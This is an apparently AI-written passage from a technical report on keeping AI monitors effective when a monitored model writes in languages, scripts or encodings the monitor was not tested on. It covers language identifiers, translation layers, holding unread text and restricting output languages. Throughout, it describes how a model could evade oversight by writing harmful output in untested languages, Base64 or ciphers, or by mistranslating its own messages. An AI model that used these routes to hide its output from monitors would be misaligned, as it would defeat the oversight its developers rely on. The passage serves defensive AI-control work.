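3. Identify the language and script of each part of the text.
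4. Compare them with a list of the languages and scripts in which the developer has tested the monitor.

Suppose an agent sends a supplier an English email with a letter attached in Base64. The letter has to be decoded first, because a language identifier can't detect the language of text encoded in Base64. The identifier then finds that the first page is in English and the second in Swahili. If the monitor has done well in tests on English but not on Swahili, it can score the email and the first page, but the developer needs a rule for what to do with the unread second page.

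### Encodings and characters

Decoding is usually easy because files and emails tend to state which encoding they use. The system may have to decode more than once, since an attached email can have attachments of its own. A monitor can sometimes read encoded text without a decoder. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) found that models often understand rare ciphers better than they reason in them. But a decoder is more dependable, and the developer can treat anything it fails to decode as unread text.

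The next step deals with characters that computers can store in more than one way. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, has a single character for Ç but also allows C followed by a separate cedilla. The two look identical on a screen, but a program that compares the numbers will treat them as different. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines standard forms that remove such differences. Two of them are useful here:

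- *NFC* splits combined characters into their parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and joins the parts again where a combined character exists. Both versions of Ç become the single character.
- *NFKC* does the same and also replaces characters that are only variants of others. Typeset documents often contain "fi" as one joined character, so a search for "file" can miss the word. NFKC turns the joined character into an f and an i.

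NFKC can also change the meaning of a text. For example, it turns superscripts into ordinary characters, so 2⁵ becomes 25. The standard warns against applying it blindly, and the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* page recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as usernames. A developer could give the monitor the NFC version to read and keep an NFKC copy for keyword searches. Joining two normalised texts can produce one that isn't normalised, so the system should assemble the whole message before normalising it.

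Neither form changes the language or the spelling. Both leave ASCII text unchanged, including Hindi written in plain Latin letters and English encoded in Base64. They also keep look-alike letters from different scripts separate, such as the Latin and Cyrillic o. The Unicode Consortium covers look-alike characters in another standard.

Some systems go further and correct informal spelling, but people disagree about how much to correct. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compared the instructions that translators of social media posts had followed for four datasets. All four sets of translators corrected spelling and grammar. One set also removed repeated letters and emphatic capitals, while the other three kept them in the translation. Language models tend to tidy up such text even without instructions to do so. The original text may be more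 useful to a monitor, because capitals and repeated exclamation marks can make a message threatening. The monitor should therefore have the original as well as any corrected version.

### Converting between scripts

Converting romanised text back to its usual script is harder than normalising it, because a word can often be romanised in several ways. The Soviet leader Хрущёв is Khrushchev in English, Chruščov in Czech and Chruschtschow in German. Tichý and Libovický (2026) note in *CHALIS*, a set of hard cases for language identifiers, that conventions differ between languages and communities and change over time. In everyday messages, people often follow no convention, so the Hindi word for "not" may appear as *nahin*, *nahi* or *nahee*.

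Romanising can also lose information. Hindi has two consonants that people usually write as a plain *t* in Latin letters, so a program has to recognise the word to choose the right one. Conversion is more reliable where an established standard exists, as it does for Kazakh in Arabic script.

Guard models did little better than chance on romanised Hindi, so converting it to Devanagari might help a monitor considerably. But conversion errors could reduce the gain, and the developer would have to test the monitor on converted text to find out how much conversion helps.

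### How accurate language identifiers are

A language identifier is a small classifier that takes a text and returns its language, usually with a probability. Many of the most widely used ones are built on fastText, which represents a text by adding up numerical codes for its words and short sequences of letters, and picks the language that fits best. These identifiers are fast. In a test reported in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), GlotLID, which covers about 2,000 languages, processed 3,945 documents a second. At that speed, it could label 100,000 outputs in under half a minute.

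Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had speakers of 109 languages label text from the web, and used it to test eight identifiers. These are the F1 scores of four of them, averaged over the languages that each one supports:

| Identifier | Professionally translated sentences | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 |
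| fastText | 92.2 | 72.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 |

CLD2's score covers only 68 of the languages, while GlotLID's covers 96, so the table doesn't show that CLD2 is the best choice for web text. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues combined all their test data and kept only the 76 languages that seven of the identifiers share, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 84.7.

Most users would also find that the identifiers work better on web text than the scores suggest. The average gives every language equal weight, and four of the 109 have only a single line of text, so a few mistakes can lower it a lot. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of GlotLID on 58 of the languages. GlotLID labelled 94.6% of the text correctly, although its average F1 was only 83.5. The paper's own identifier, also called MixLID, labelled 96.8% correctly, with an average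 F1 of 85.8. Both identifiers therefore do well on most of the text but much worse on some of the rarer languages, which a monitor is least likely to read.

Labels for rare languages are often wrong even when the identifier seldom makes mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100,000 outputs are in Wolof, and the identifier finds all ten but also labels 0.1% of the others as Wolof. That adds about 100 mistakes, so only 9% of the outputs labelled Wolof are in Wolof. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case from 2020. An identifier had a median F1 of 98% on a benchmark, but when its developers used it to collect web text, the median share of text with the right label was 5%.

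### Which mistakes matter to a monitor

The most serious mistake is to label a text in an untested language as being in a tested one. The monitor then scores a text it may not be able to read, and nobody finds out. The opposite mistake wastes a reviewer's time. Confusing two tested languages does little harm unless the monitor uses different thresholds for them. If the developer holds texts in both of two untested languages, confusing them makes no difference.

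An identifier can therefore be more useful than its accuracy suggests. In the *SomaliWeb v1* test, GlotLID mislabelled 11 of 40 Somali texts, mostly as unrelated languages such as Wolof and Kinyarwanda. A developer would still have held all 11 if the monitor had not been tested in any of the languages GlotLID assigned to them. FastText recognised only 3 of the 40 texts as Somali. Whether that matters depends on how many of the other 37 it labelled as languages the monitor had been tested in.

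Closely related languages are hard to tell apart, and some sentences are correct in more than one. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is both Czech and Slovak. On sentences like this, Tichý and Libovický found that OpenLID chose Czech 91% of the time, GlotLID 83% and fastText 38%. A monitor that reads either language can read the sentence, so the label hardly matters. But an identifier that works sentence by sentence may report that a Slovak email keeps switching to Czech, and the developer would then hold the email for no good reason.

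Requiring two identifiers to agree makes false labels rarer, but it can leave text in related languages unlabelled. Fedorova and colleagues tried this on posts in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian by about 120 Twitter users. The two identifiers never agreed, so a monitoring system with that rule would have held every post.

A change of script causes larger failures. When Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian text to Latin letters, three of the four identifiers they tested scored zero in every language. The fourth, GCLD3, scored 0.76 out of 1 for Russian and 0.68 for Bulgarian, probably because it has separate labels for those two languages in Latin letters. The failure therefore comes at least partly from training, and a developer who expects romanised text can look for an identifier trained on it.

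Language identifiers are less accurate on short texts, which contain less evidence of their language. According to figures quoted in *Infini-News* (2026), Lingua, an identifier designed for short text, is about 99% accurate on full sentences, 94% on pairs of words and 74% on single words. Agents write a lot of short text, such as file names, search queries and subject lines. The system could identify the language of these together with the message or task they belong to, instead of one at a time.

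Computer code is a problem for many language identifiers because they have no label for "none of these". Fedorova and colleagues found that code, garbled characters and text in unsupported languages are all labelled as some supported language. In one large web collection, much of this material was labelled Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. Their new version, OpenLID-v3, covers 194 languages and has an extra label for text that isn't a language. The developer of a coding agent could also separate comments and messages from the code before identifying their language, since these are written for people.

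### Texts in more than one language

A single label can hide a lot of text in another language. If an email has 900 words of English and 100 of Hausa, an identifier will probably label it English. The monitor would then score the whole email, including the Hausa.

*AdaMame* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) reports this problem in a common measure of whether a model reasons in the language of the question. The measure takes the most likely language of the whole reasoning trace and gives a score of 1.0 if it matches the question's. One trace, for a German question about the price of a book, scored 1.0 even though it opened with "Let's solve the problem", continued in German, and then kept switching between the two languages.

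The identifier was not to blame. Ki and colleagues used Lingua, which was right for every question they checked and for 99.2% of longer reasoning traces. But it can't describe a mixed text with one label. They therefore used a stricter measure from earlier work, the *language confusion pass rate* (LCPR), which combines two shares:

- the line-level pass rate (LPR), the share of traces in which every line is in the right language
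- the word-level pass rate (WPR), the share of those traces that also contain no stray foreign words

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

If 80 of 100 traces pass the line check and 60 of those 80 also pass the word check, the two rates are 0.80 and 0.75, and the LCPR is 0.77. The German trace scored zero.

The difference between the measures affects many traces. Ki and colleagues found more than one language in 82.0% of the traces from a model that other researchers had trained to reason in the language of the question, up from 56.7% before that training.

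LCPR would need changing before a monitor could use it. For languages in non-Latin scripts, its word check looks only for English words, the ones a monitor is most likely to understand, but a developer needs to know how much of a text is in languages nobody has tested the monitor on.

An ordinary identifier asked for its two most likely languages rarely names both languages in a mixed sentence. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested this on sentences that mixed two languages. The best result was for Basque and Spanish, with both languages correct in 16% of sentences, and most results were close to zero. The identifiers usually found one of the two. Their second choice may often have been a close relative of the first, because they had learned to pick one language rather than list several.

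Newer methods handle mixed-language text better. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) raised the share of texts labelled with exactly the right languages from 34% to 78% for Turkish–English, but only from 10% to 34% for Hindi–English. MixLID, which labels each word separately, was right for 93.2% of words on a benchmark of 11 language pairs, compared with 34% to 72% for three older tools. Most of the pairs combine English with a European language, and none includes an African or South Asian language, so MixLID's accuracy on Hausa mixed into English is uncertain.

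Even at that accuracy, a developer can't hold every text with a word in an untested language. In a 1,000-word email, an error rate of 5% would mean 50 wrong labels, and many ordinary emails contain foreign names or names of dishes. A more practical rule would hold only texts with a long enough stretch in an untested language. The developer can set the minimum length by running the rule on ordinary outputs and counting how many it holds.

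### Whether a monitor knows what it hasn't understood

Asking the monitor whether it understood the text would be simpler, but this works only if the monitor can judge its own understanding. The evidence on whether it can is indirect.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested whether general language models can identify the language of a text. On 76 widely supported languages, GPT-5 did almost as well as GlotLID, a much smaller and cheaper program, with an F1 of 91.8 against 93.5. On 1,351 languages, GPT-5 scored 70.3 and GlotLID 90.0. The comparison favours GlotLID because the test included Bible translations, which are also GlotLID's main training data for many rare languages. Still, GlotLID is at least as good at this job as GPT-5, and a monitor weaker than GPT-5 would probably do worse.

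Naming a language is also different from understanding it, and a model might understand a text in a Bantu language but give the language the wrong name. Du and colleagues' results are more relevant to whether a monitor can tell when it has misread a text. In Tamil, their models' accuracy fell by more than their confidence did, so their confidence reflected only part of their difficulty. A monitor with the same fault would report that it had understood some texts it had misread.

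A developer could test this by giving the monitor passages in many languages, asking whether it understood each one, and then asking questions about the content. Until a monitor passes such a test, its report of whether it understood a text can be a reason to hold the text but shouldn't be a reason to release it. The list of tested languages is a safer guide because it is based on measured detection rates.

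### Passing, blocking or holding unread text

The developer can let unread text pass, block it, or hold it until a translation layer or a person has dealt with it.

Letting unread output pass takes no extra work at first and causes no delay. It may be reasonable if other controls already limit what the agent can do and its messages can't do much harm. The risk depends on who chooses the language. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs a day, of which ten are harmful and 2% are in languages the monitor can't read. If harm is equally common in every language, about one harmful output will pass unread every five days. If the model chooses the language and writes all its harmful outputs in languages the monitor can't read, all ten will pass every day.

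Blocking stops all of these, along with about 2,000 harmless outputs. An agent whose note to itself is blocked can rewrite it in another language, but a customer who needs an answer in Wolof would get no service. Blocking therefore suits a company that works in a few languages much better than one with customers all over the world.

Holding avoids both problems but takes a lot of reviewers' time. If each of the 2,000 texts takes three minutes to review, the work comes to 100 hours a day. That requires more than twelve people who can read the languages involved, working eight-hour days. They would spend about 500 hours for each harmful output they found if harm is equally common in every language, but about ten hours if the model had put all ten harmful outputs in unread languages.

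Mistakes by the identifier can cost more than the unread text itself. The table shows the effect of wrongly holding some of the 98,000 outputs that the monitor can read:

| Readable outputs wrongly held | Total held per day | Reviewer hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 2,490 | 124.5 |
| 5% | 6,900 | 345 |

A developer should therefore run the identifier on the model's real outputs and measure how often it mistakes a tested language for an untested one. Testing on clean benchmark sentences would probably give too low a figure.

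Several choices reduce the work. A translation layer could handle most held texts. If it handled 90% of them, people would need ten hours to read the remaining 200. The system could also hold only text that is about to have an effect, such as an email to a customer or a command based on an unread reasoning trace, and reviewers could check a sample of the rest later. Reviewing one in ten would show roughly how common harm is in unread text, but it would come too late to prevent that harm.

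The developer also has to decide what happens when reviewers fall behind. If the system releases texts after a fixed wait, some will pass unreviewed whenever the queue is long. A better way to shorten the queue is to test the monitor in the languages that fill it. If half the held texts are in Swahili and the monitor reads Swahili well, adding Swahili to the list would save 50 reviewer hours a day.

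## Translating text before the monitor reads it

A translation layer could deal with most of the text that a developer would otherwise hold for a person to read. Suppose an agent writes to a supplier in Swahili, and the developer has tested the monitor only in English:

1. A language identifier labels the email as Swahili.
2. A translator turns it into English.
3. Simple checks look for signs that the translation failed, such as an empty result or one that is still in Swahili.
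4. The monitor scores the English version, and the system releases or blocks the original email.

The translation only has to preserve whatever would cause the monitor to flag the text. It doesn't have to read well, because the supplier never sees it. A developer could instead train a monitor on translated examples, but a translation layer works with their existing monitor.

### Who does the translating

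The developer can't trust the monitored model's translations any more than its other outputs, even if the model is the best translator available. If the model writes an email that misleads a supplier, its English translation of that email could also mislead the monitor, either on purpose or because the model repeats its mistake. The developer therefore needs a separate translator that it trusts as much as the monitor and has tested just as carefully.

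The monitor could translate for itself, but a model of similar size that specialises in translation can usually translate more languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of translation models from Meta, some of which are versions of the general model Llama 3 with further training in many languages. The table gives the models' ChrF++ scores, which measure how closely their English translations match human ones by comparing short sequences of letters and words, on a scale from 0 to 100.

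| Model | Parameters | High-resource languages | Mid-resource | Low-resource | Very low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual MT (Llama version) | 1 billion | 63.0 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 24.1 |
| Omnilingual MT (Llama version) | 8 billion | 65.1 | 53.5 | 38.7 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 61.0 | 39.8 | 27.5 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 65.0 | 47.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

The smallest translator beats a general model eight times its size in every column, and it beats the 70-billion-parameter model in mid- and low-resource languages. A small translator also takes little compute to run and is probably not capable enough to do much harm itself. Alastruey and colleagues found that many models can interpret languages they can't write, which suits a translator that only has to write English.

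### Languages covered and languages translated well

Omnilingual MT covers more than 1,600 languages, but it translates most of them poorly. Researchers tested it on Bible passages in 1,560 languages and estimated how people would rate the English translations. The best version was "passable" in about 440 languages and "good" in about 130. An earlier Meta system, NLLB-200, was passable in 221, about half as many, and good in about the same number.

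"Passable" roughly means that the system conveys the core meaning of most sentences. That may be enough to tell what an email is about, but a monitor may need to catch one harmful sentence among fifty harmless ones. The ratings are also estimates from an automatic measure, and an agent's emails about invoices or software have little in common with the Bible. A developer should test the translator on the kind of text its agents write.

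The same project includes OmniTOX, a classifier that looks for toxic text in any of the 1,600 languages without translating it first. It averaged an AUC of 0.86 across 30 languages, but nobody has tested it in the rest.

### Whether translating first improves detection

Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, compared direct and translated detection of toxic text in 17 languages. They built 27 pipelines from five translation systems and nine toxicity detectors, and tested them on text that people had written and labelled. Some of the classifiers had trained on data from the same source as the test, which gives them a large advantage. The table calls these "matched" and gives the AUC of the best pipeline of each kind for eleven of the languages:

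| Language | Unmatched classifier, original text | Matched classifier, original text | Translation, then an English classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
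| Tamil | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |

Translating the text first outperformed the best unmatched classifier in 13 of 16 languages and the best matched classifier in three of seven. A developer with labelled examples in a language may therefore do as well or better by training on them, but few developers have them for rare languages.

Four of the 13 wins mean very little because the AUC in those languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) stayed below 0.5 even after translation, which is worse than guessing. The tests in these languages and in Hindi all come from one collection of abusive comments, and all five gave scores below 0.5, so the fault may lie in the data. If the labels were reversed, for example, the true AUC for Tamil would be 0.58 without translation and 0.56 with it, and translation would have made detection slightly worse.

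Excluding these five languages and Hebrew, which also scored below 0.5, translation beat the unmatched classifiers in nine of ten languages. This is convincing, but all ten have plenty of text on the web. The comparison also favours translation somewhat, because the researchers picked the best pipeline after seeing the results, and translation gave them more combinations to pick from. When they used the same classifier with and without translation, translation did better in 12 of the 16 languages.

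Bell and colleagues studied what makes translation useful by using one fixed classifier for the original text and another for the translations. Translating helped more in languages with more text and in those with better translations. A translation layer therefore seems to help least in the languages that a monitor is likely to read worst. Amharic had the least text of the 17 languages and the highest score after translation, but one dataset is weak evidence against the general pattern.

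Most of these detectors were small classifiers, while a monitor is usually a language model. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B as both translator and judge. In six of seven low-resource languages, it judged more accurately after translating the text than when it read the original. Translating and judging in separate steps may therefore help even when the same model does both. A small English classifier judged the translations more accurately than Llama did, also in six of the seven languages.

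This seems to contradict the finding that translation helps less in low-resource languages, but the comparisons differ. A small Llama model may read those languages so badly that even a poor translation helps. The doubtful data could also explain the discrepancy. The seven languages with the least text in the study are Amharic and the six with AUCs below 0.5. If the researchers counted those seven as low-resource, the finding is weak.

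### How translation errors reduce detection

A harmful text gets past the translation layer if the translator loses the harm or if the monitor misses it in a good translation. Let *u* be the share of harmful texts with usable translations. Then

detection rate = *u* × (rate on usable translations) + (1 − *u*) × (rate on the rest)

Suppose the monitor catches 95% of harmful texts with usable translations and 20% of the others. If 90% of the translations are usable, the total is

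0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875

If only half are usable, it falls to

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.575

Whether translation is worth using depends on how well the monitor reads the original text. If the monitor catches 30% of harmful texts without translation, translating them improves detection when more than about 13% of the translations are usable. If it already catches 80%, more than 80% of the translations must be usable.

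Detection depends on the share of *harmful* texts that the translator handles well, which ordinary quality tests don't measure. A translator could translate 98% of everyday emails well but soften half of all threats. The detection rate for threats would then be 0.575, even though nearly every translation the developer checked would seem fine.

The system in *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) shows how large the loss can be. It identifies the language of a text, translates the text into English if necessary, and passes it to a guard model with 3 billion parameters. The guard was right about 97.2% of a set of English responses. The whole system was right about 70.4% of translations of 500 responses into 132 languages.

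Much of that loss probably came from the translator. It originally handled about 50 languages, and the researchers trained it on about 80 more. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, averaged 39.7 for the original languages and 19.1 for the new ones. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low safety scores in several languages to specific translation failures and noted that the translator adds another point of failure.

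If the guard was right 97.2% of the time on usable translations and only half the time on the rest, the formula gives a rough estimate that 43% of the translations were usable. Newer translators are much better, so the same design should now lose less accuracy, but a developer should still test the whole system in each language.

### What translation does to irregular text

Translators have to decide what to do with slang, misspellings, emojis and swearing, and some of their choices destroy evidence. Nishimwe and colleagues sort these choices into five actions:

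| Action | What the translator does | Example | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise | Replaces irregular text with standard text | French "ouiii" becomes "yes" | Easier to read, but the emphasis is gone |
| Copy | Leaves it as it is | A username or emoji stays unchanged | Keeps the evidence, but any foreign words stay unread |
| Transfer | Finds an equally irregular equivalent | "ouiii" becomes "yesss" | Keeps both the meaning and the tone |
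| Omit | Skips it | A username disappears | The evidence is gone |
| Censor | Puts something milder in its place | A crude phrase for a blunder becomes "made a mistake" | The text looks less alarming than it is |

Omitting and censoring text do the most damage. If a translator drops a username, the monitor may be unable to identify who a threat is aimed at. Normalising sometimes helps, because a swear word that the writer partly hid is easier to recognise when spelled out.

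Nishimwe and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B, a general language model, dropped usernames at the start of posts and softened swearing by default when it translated. The guidelines they studied didn't tell human translators to omit or censor anything. Explicit instructions to the model helped, but not reliably. Telling it to keep profanity sometimes made it add swear words that weren't in the original, which could cause false alarms in a monitoring system.

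An automatic quality score may not reveal any of this. Nishimwe and colleagues used one that compares a translation with the original, and it gave nearly the same result whatever instructions the model had followed. A developer should instead check a sample of translations for the details that matter to its monitor, such as names, amounts, threats and requests for secrecy.

Translation systems can introduce toxic content as well as obscure it, as *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) points out. The survey advises against treating translation as a neutral step before detection.

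Formal documents have a similar problem. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, such as changing "must" to "should" or removing a "not". A small model then translated the altered text into English so that a reader could compare it with the English manual. At first, the model's translations showed many of the errors. After the model was trained on the same manufacturer's manuals, its translation-quality scores were higher, but its translations no longer showed many of the errors, most often because they turned a weakened obligation back into "must".

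The model had learned in training to reproduce the manufacturer's standard English. In the two manuals Oksanen used for testing, 69% and 42% of the text also appeared word for word in the training manuals, so the model may often have been recalling a sentence from its training data instead of translating.

A translator trained on a company's ordinary emails might turn an unusual instruction into the usual one. This is a serious risk for a translation layer, because a monitor looks for departures from the routine. A developer who wants to train a translator on company documents should first make small changes to some texts and check that the changes appear in the translations.

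### Treating a refusal as a flag

Language models sometimes refuse to translate text that seems harmful. A monitoring system could treat a refusal as a reason to hold the text as possibly harmful. The system should at least not score the refusal as if it were the translation, because the monitor would give a polite English apology a low suspicion score.

A system that relied on a translation model's refusals to detect harmful text would miss most of it. To make training data for a guard model, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) had models translate harmful English prompts into about 45 other languages. The models typically refused to translate 5% to 20% of the prompts, and more in low-resource languages.

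Many refusals also concern harmless text. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested two older models on ordinary benchmark sentences. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of the translations and PaLM-2 for 0.12%, always because the sentence touched on a subject such as drugs or explosives. One model translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish but not into Czech. Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 3% of the social media posts that Nishimwe and colleagues gave it, and up to 8% when told to preserve features such as profanity. It also refused some posts only because they were very short. *LLMs for Translation* (2025) gives the example of court testimony about an assault, which has to contain disturbing language and needs an accurate translation.

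The system also has to recognise refusals. In the HaloGuard project, a keyword check missed a refusal because it was in Swahili, and the pipeline stored it as a harmless example. The developers switched to comparing each output's meaning with 16 typical refusals, which clearly separated refusals from translations. Bell and colleagues used a classifier to find refusals, but when people checked a sample in Levantine Arabic, only 40% of the outputs it had flagged were refusals.

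Another option is to use a translator that conveys harmful content accurately instead of refusing, so that the monitor can judge the content itself. Bell and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on translation, which lowered the refusal rate in every language. The new version translated everything in the sample that people checked. The training raised the AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text, but it could make detection worse in low-resource ones.

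### Checking the translation

Some translation failures are easy to detect. A model may copy the original instead of translating it, as Grok 4.3 often did with Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhism, in Metzger's *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026). A language identifier can catch this. A model may also get stuck repeating itself, which happened in over a quarter of one system's Yoruba translations in the HaloGuard project. A simple program can catch this by counting repeated words. The monitoring system can then hold any translation that fails either check.

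A fluent translation with the wrong meaning is much harder to detect than a garbled one. One common check is *back-translation*, where the system translates the English version back into the original language and compares the result with the original text. If the two differ a lot, one of the translations is probably wrong.

Metzger tested whether back-translation could detect major errors in 3,000 English translations of Pali passages, deliberately including many difficult ones. GPT-5.5 translated each translation back into Pali, and a program measured how much of the original wording returned. This score separated translations with major errors from the rest with an AUC of 0.824. The lowest-scoring 20% of translations contained 67.1% of the major errors, but only 23.2% of the translations in that group had one.

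Back-translation can fail in two ways. Translating the text back may correct a mistake in the first translation and so hide it. Burkert and colleagues note this objection, although they use round-trip translation in their own benchmark. Translating back may also introduce new mistakes, which make a good translation look bad. The second failure is probably common in low-resource languages, because models write them less well than they read them.

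A more accurate check is to have a strong model read the original and the translation together. In Metzger's study, a panel of three models stronger than the translators detected major translation errors with an AUC of 0.970, compared with 0.885 for a panel of models about as strong as the translators. The stronger panel's score may be too high, because the same three models had also decided which translations contained major errors, with a human translation to help them. Against Metzger's own verdicts on a smaller sample, the stronger panel scored 0.924 and the other 0.789.

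A model that can check a Hausa translation has to read Hausa well. If the developer trusts such a model, it could use that model as the monitor and skip the translation. Using it only to check translations makes more sense when the model is too expensive to run on all the text, or when it can compare two texts but hasn't learned to judge harm.

Weak checkers can reject good translations. In a small HaloGuard test, a model meant to confirm that translations kept their harmful meaning rejected 29 of 30 in Amharic, although a manual review found them accurate. The developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Oksanen's trained checker caught most planted errors, but most of its alerts on real Finnish text were false.

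### Scoring the original as well

The monitor can score both the original and the translation, and the system can flag the text if either score is high enough. The original contains everything the translator left out or toned down, and even a monitor that reads the language badly may recognise a name, an amount or a piece of code.

Suppose the monitor catches 30% of harmful texts in the original language and 87.5% in translation. If its misses were independent, it would catch

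1 − 0.70 × 0.125 = 0.9125

or about 91% of them. With only half of the translations usable, the total would rise from 57.5% to about 70%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a rare word or an unusual phrase can defeat both the translator and the monitor. If the monitor catches nothing in the original that it misses in the translation, there is no gain at all.

Bell and colleagues didn't test this combination, so its value is uncertain. A developer could easily measure it by running the monitor on the same labelled texts in the original language, in translation and in both. The developer should also try putting both versions in one prompt, since the translation may help the monitor interpret the original.

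### False alarms and delay

Bad translations can also make harmless text look suspicious. Suppose the monitor flags 2% of harmless texts with usable translations and 10% of the others. If 90% of translations are usable, the false-alarm rate is 2.8%, and if half are, it is 6%. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 2,000 unread texts a day, almost all of them harmless, at three minutes each:

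| What people review | Texts per day | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no translation layer | 2,000 | 100 |
| The monitor's flags, with 90% of translations usable | 56 | 2.8 |
| The monitor's flags, with 50% usable | 120 | 6 |
| Refusals, if the translator refuses 3% | 60 | 3 |
| The 20% of texts with the worst round trips | 400 | 20 |

Even with poor translations, reviewing the monitor's flags takes a small fraction of the time needed to read everything. Reviewing the texts that back-translation reproduces worst would take more time than all the other checks together, so a developer might back-translate only text that could do serious harm. Scoring the original text as well as the translation also adds false alarms. If the monitor flags 2% of harmless originals, the number of flags could rise from 56 to as many as 96.

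The layer also adds a delay, because the monitor can't finish until the translator has. For a single email, a few seconds hardly matter. An agent that works in Swahili for 200 steps would take ten minutes longer if translation added three seconds to each step. Checking the translations adds more time, though not necessarily much. One model that Oksanen used to compare texts with their translations took about 0.6 seconds per pair on a desktop machine. Back-translation is slower because it requires a second full translation.

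## Restricting the languages the model may write in

A translation layer would need to translate much less if the monitored model wrote only in languages the monitor reads well. A *language restriction* is a rule that limits the languages a model may write in. The permitted list could be English alone, or every language in which the developer has tested the monitor. The longer list should reduce the model's usefulness less, because the model can still choose the language that suits the task.

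### Reasoning, messages and final outputs

The rule doesn't have to be the same for everything the model writes:

| Text | Who reads it | Legitimate reasons to use another language |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The monitor, and sometimes a user or developer | Quoting a document, working out a translation |
| Messages between agents | Other models | Passing on a customer's exact words |
| Final outputs | Users, customers, colleagues | Answering people in their own language, translating, teaching a language |

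Restricting final outputs conflicts most with legitimate work. Like blocking unread text, it leaves some customers without an answer they can read, and it would make a translation service impossible. The rule suits a coding agent at an English-speaking company, because the agent would seldom need to break it.

Restricting the language of the reasoning trace affects fewer people, because most users never read it. Those who do may want to check it in their own language, but the developer can translate it for them and still give the monitor the original.

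Even this rule needs exceptions. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, collected 14,000 reasoning traces from 17 models in 23 languages and found that models often switch languages to quote the user's prompt or translate part of it. For example, an agent checking a Swahili contract has to quote its clauses. A developer could exempt passages that match the input word for word.

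Messages between agents are probably the easiest to restrict, since the developer often controls both models and neither has to use a language such as Swahili. But researchers have mostly measured the effects of restricting reasoning traces and final answers, so the downsides of restricting messages are uncertain.

A developer with an English monitor might want a model that reasons in English and answers in the user's language, and some models already do this. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave eight models maths problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic on Arabic problems, but for each of the eight languages, at least 90% of its answers were in the requested language, even on the hardest problems.

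The smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think was less dependable. It seldom reasoned in Chinese about Chinese problems, and the share of its answers written in Chinese fell from 77.6% on the easiest problems to 13.9% at the next difficulty level. A developer who lets a model reason in English should therefore check the language of its answers separately.

### Instructions and fixed openings

The simplest way to enforce a language is to instruct the model in the prompt. This works well if the model already tends to use that language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six open models questions in 11 languages and told them which language to reason in. R1-Qwen-32B nearly always reasoned in English about competition maths when told to, whatever the language of the question, but it also used English almost every time it was told to reason in French. When given a Japanese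 question and told to reason in Japanese, it used Chinese about 80% of the time.

An instruction that works on easy tasks can fail suddenly on harder ones. Shafique and Marchisio found that R1-Qwen-7B reasoned in Bengali on 97.9% of school-level problems but on only 1.6% of problems one level up. A developer who tried the instruction only on simple tasks would conclude that it worked.

A *fixed opening* is stronger than an instruction. The developer writes the first words of the reasoning trace in the required language, and the model continues from there. Qi and colleagues opened the trace with a translated sentence stating that the model would think in that language. This raised R1-Qwen-32B's compliance on competition maths from 46% to 98%. Researchers sometimes combine an instruction with a fixed opening, as in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026).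 The developer needs access to the start of the trace, and the model can still switch languages later.

### Limits on permitted tokens

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A developer can set the probability of some tokens to zero so that the model can't write them. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, blocking either all the Chinese tokens or all the English ones.

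Restricting the model's output languages is the strictest method when the two languages use different scripts, but it is much weaker when they share one. Li and colleagues distinguished Chinese from English by checking whether each token was made of ASCII characters. A similar rule would treat most Swahili as English.

### Rewards during training

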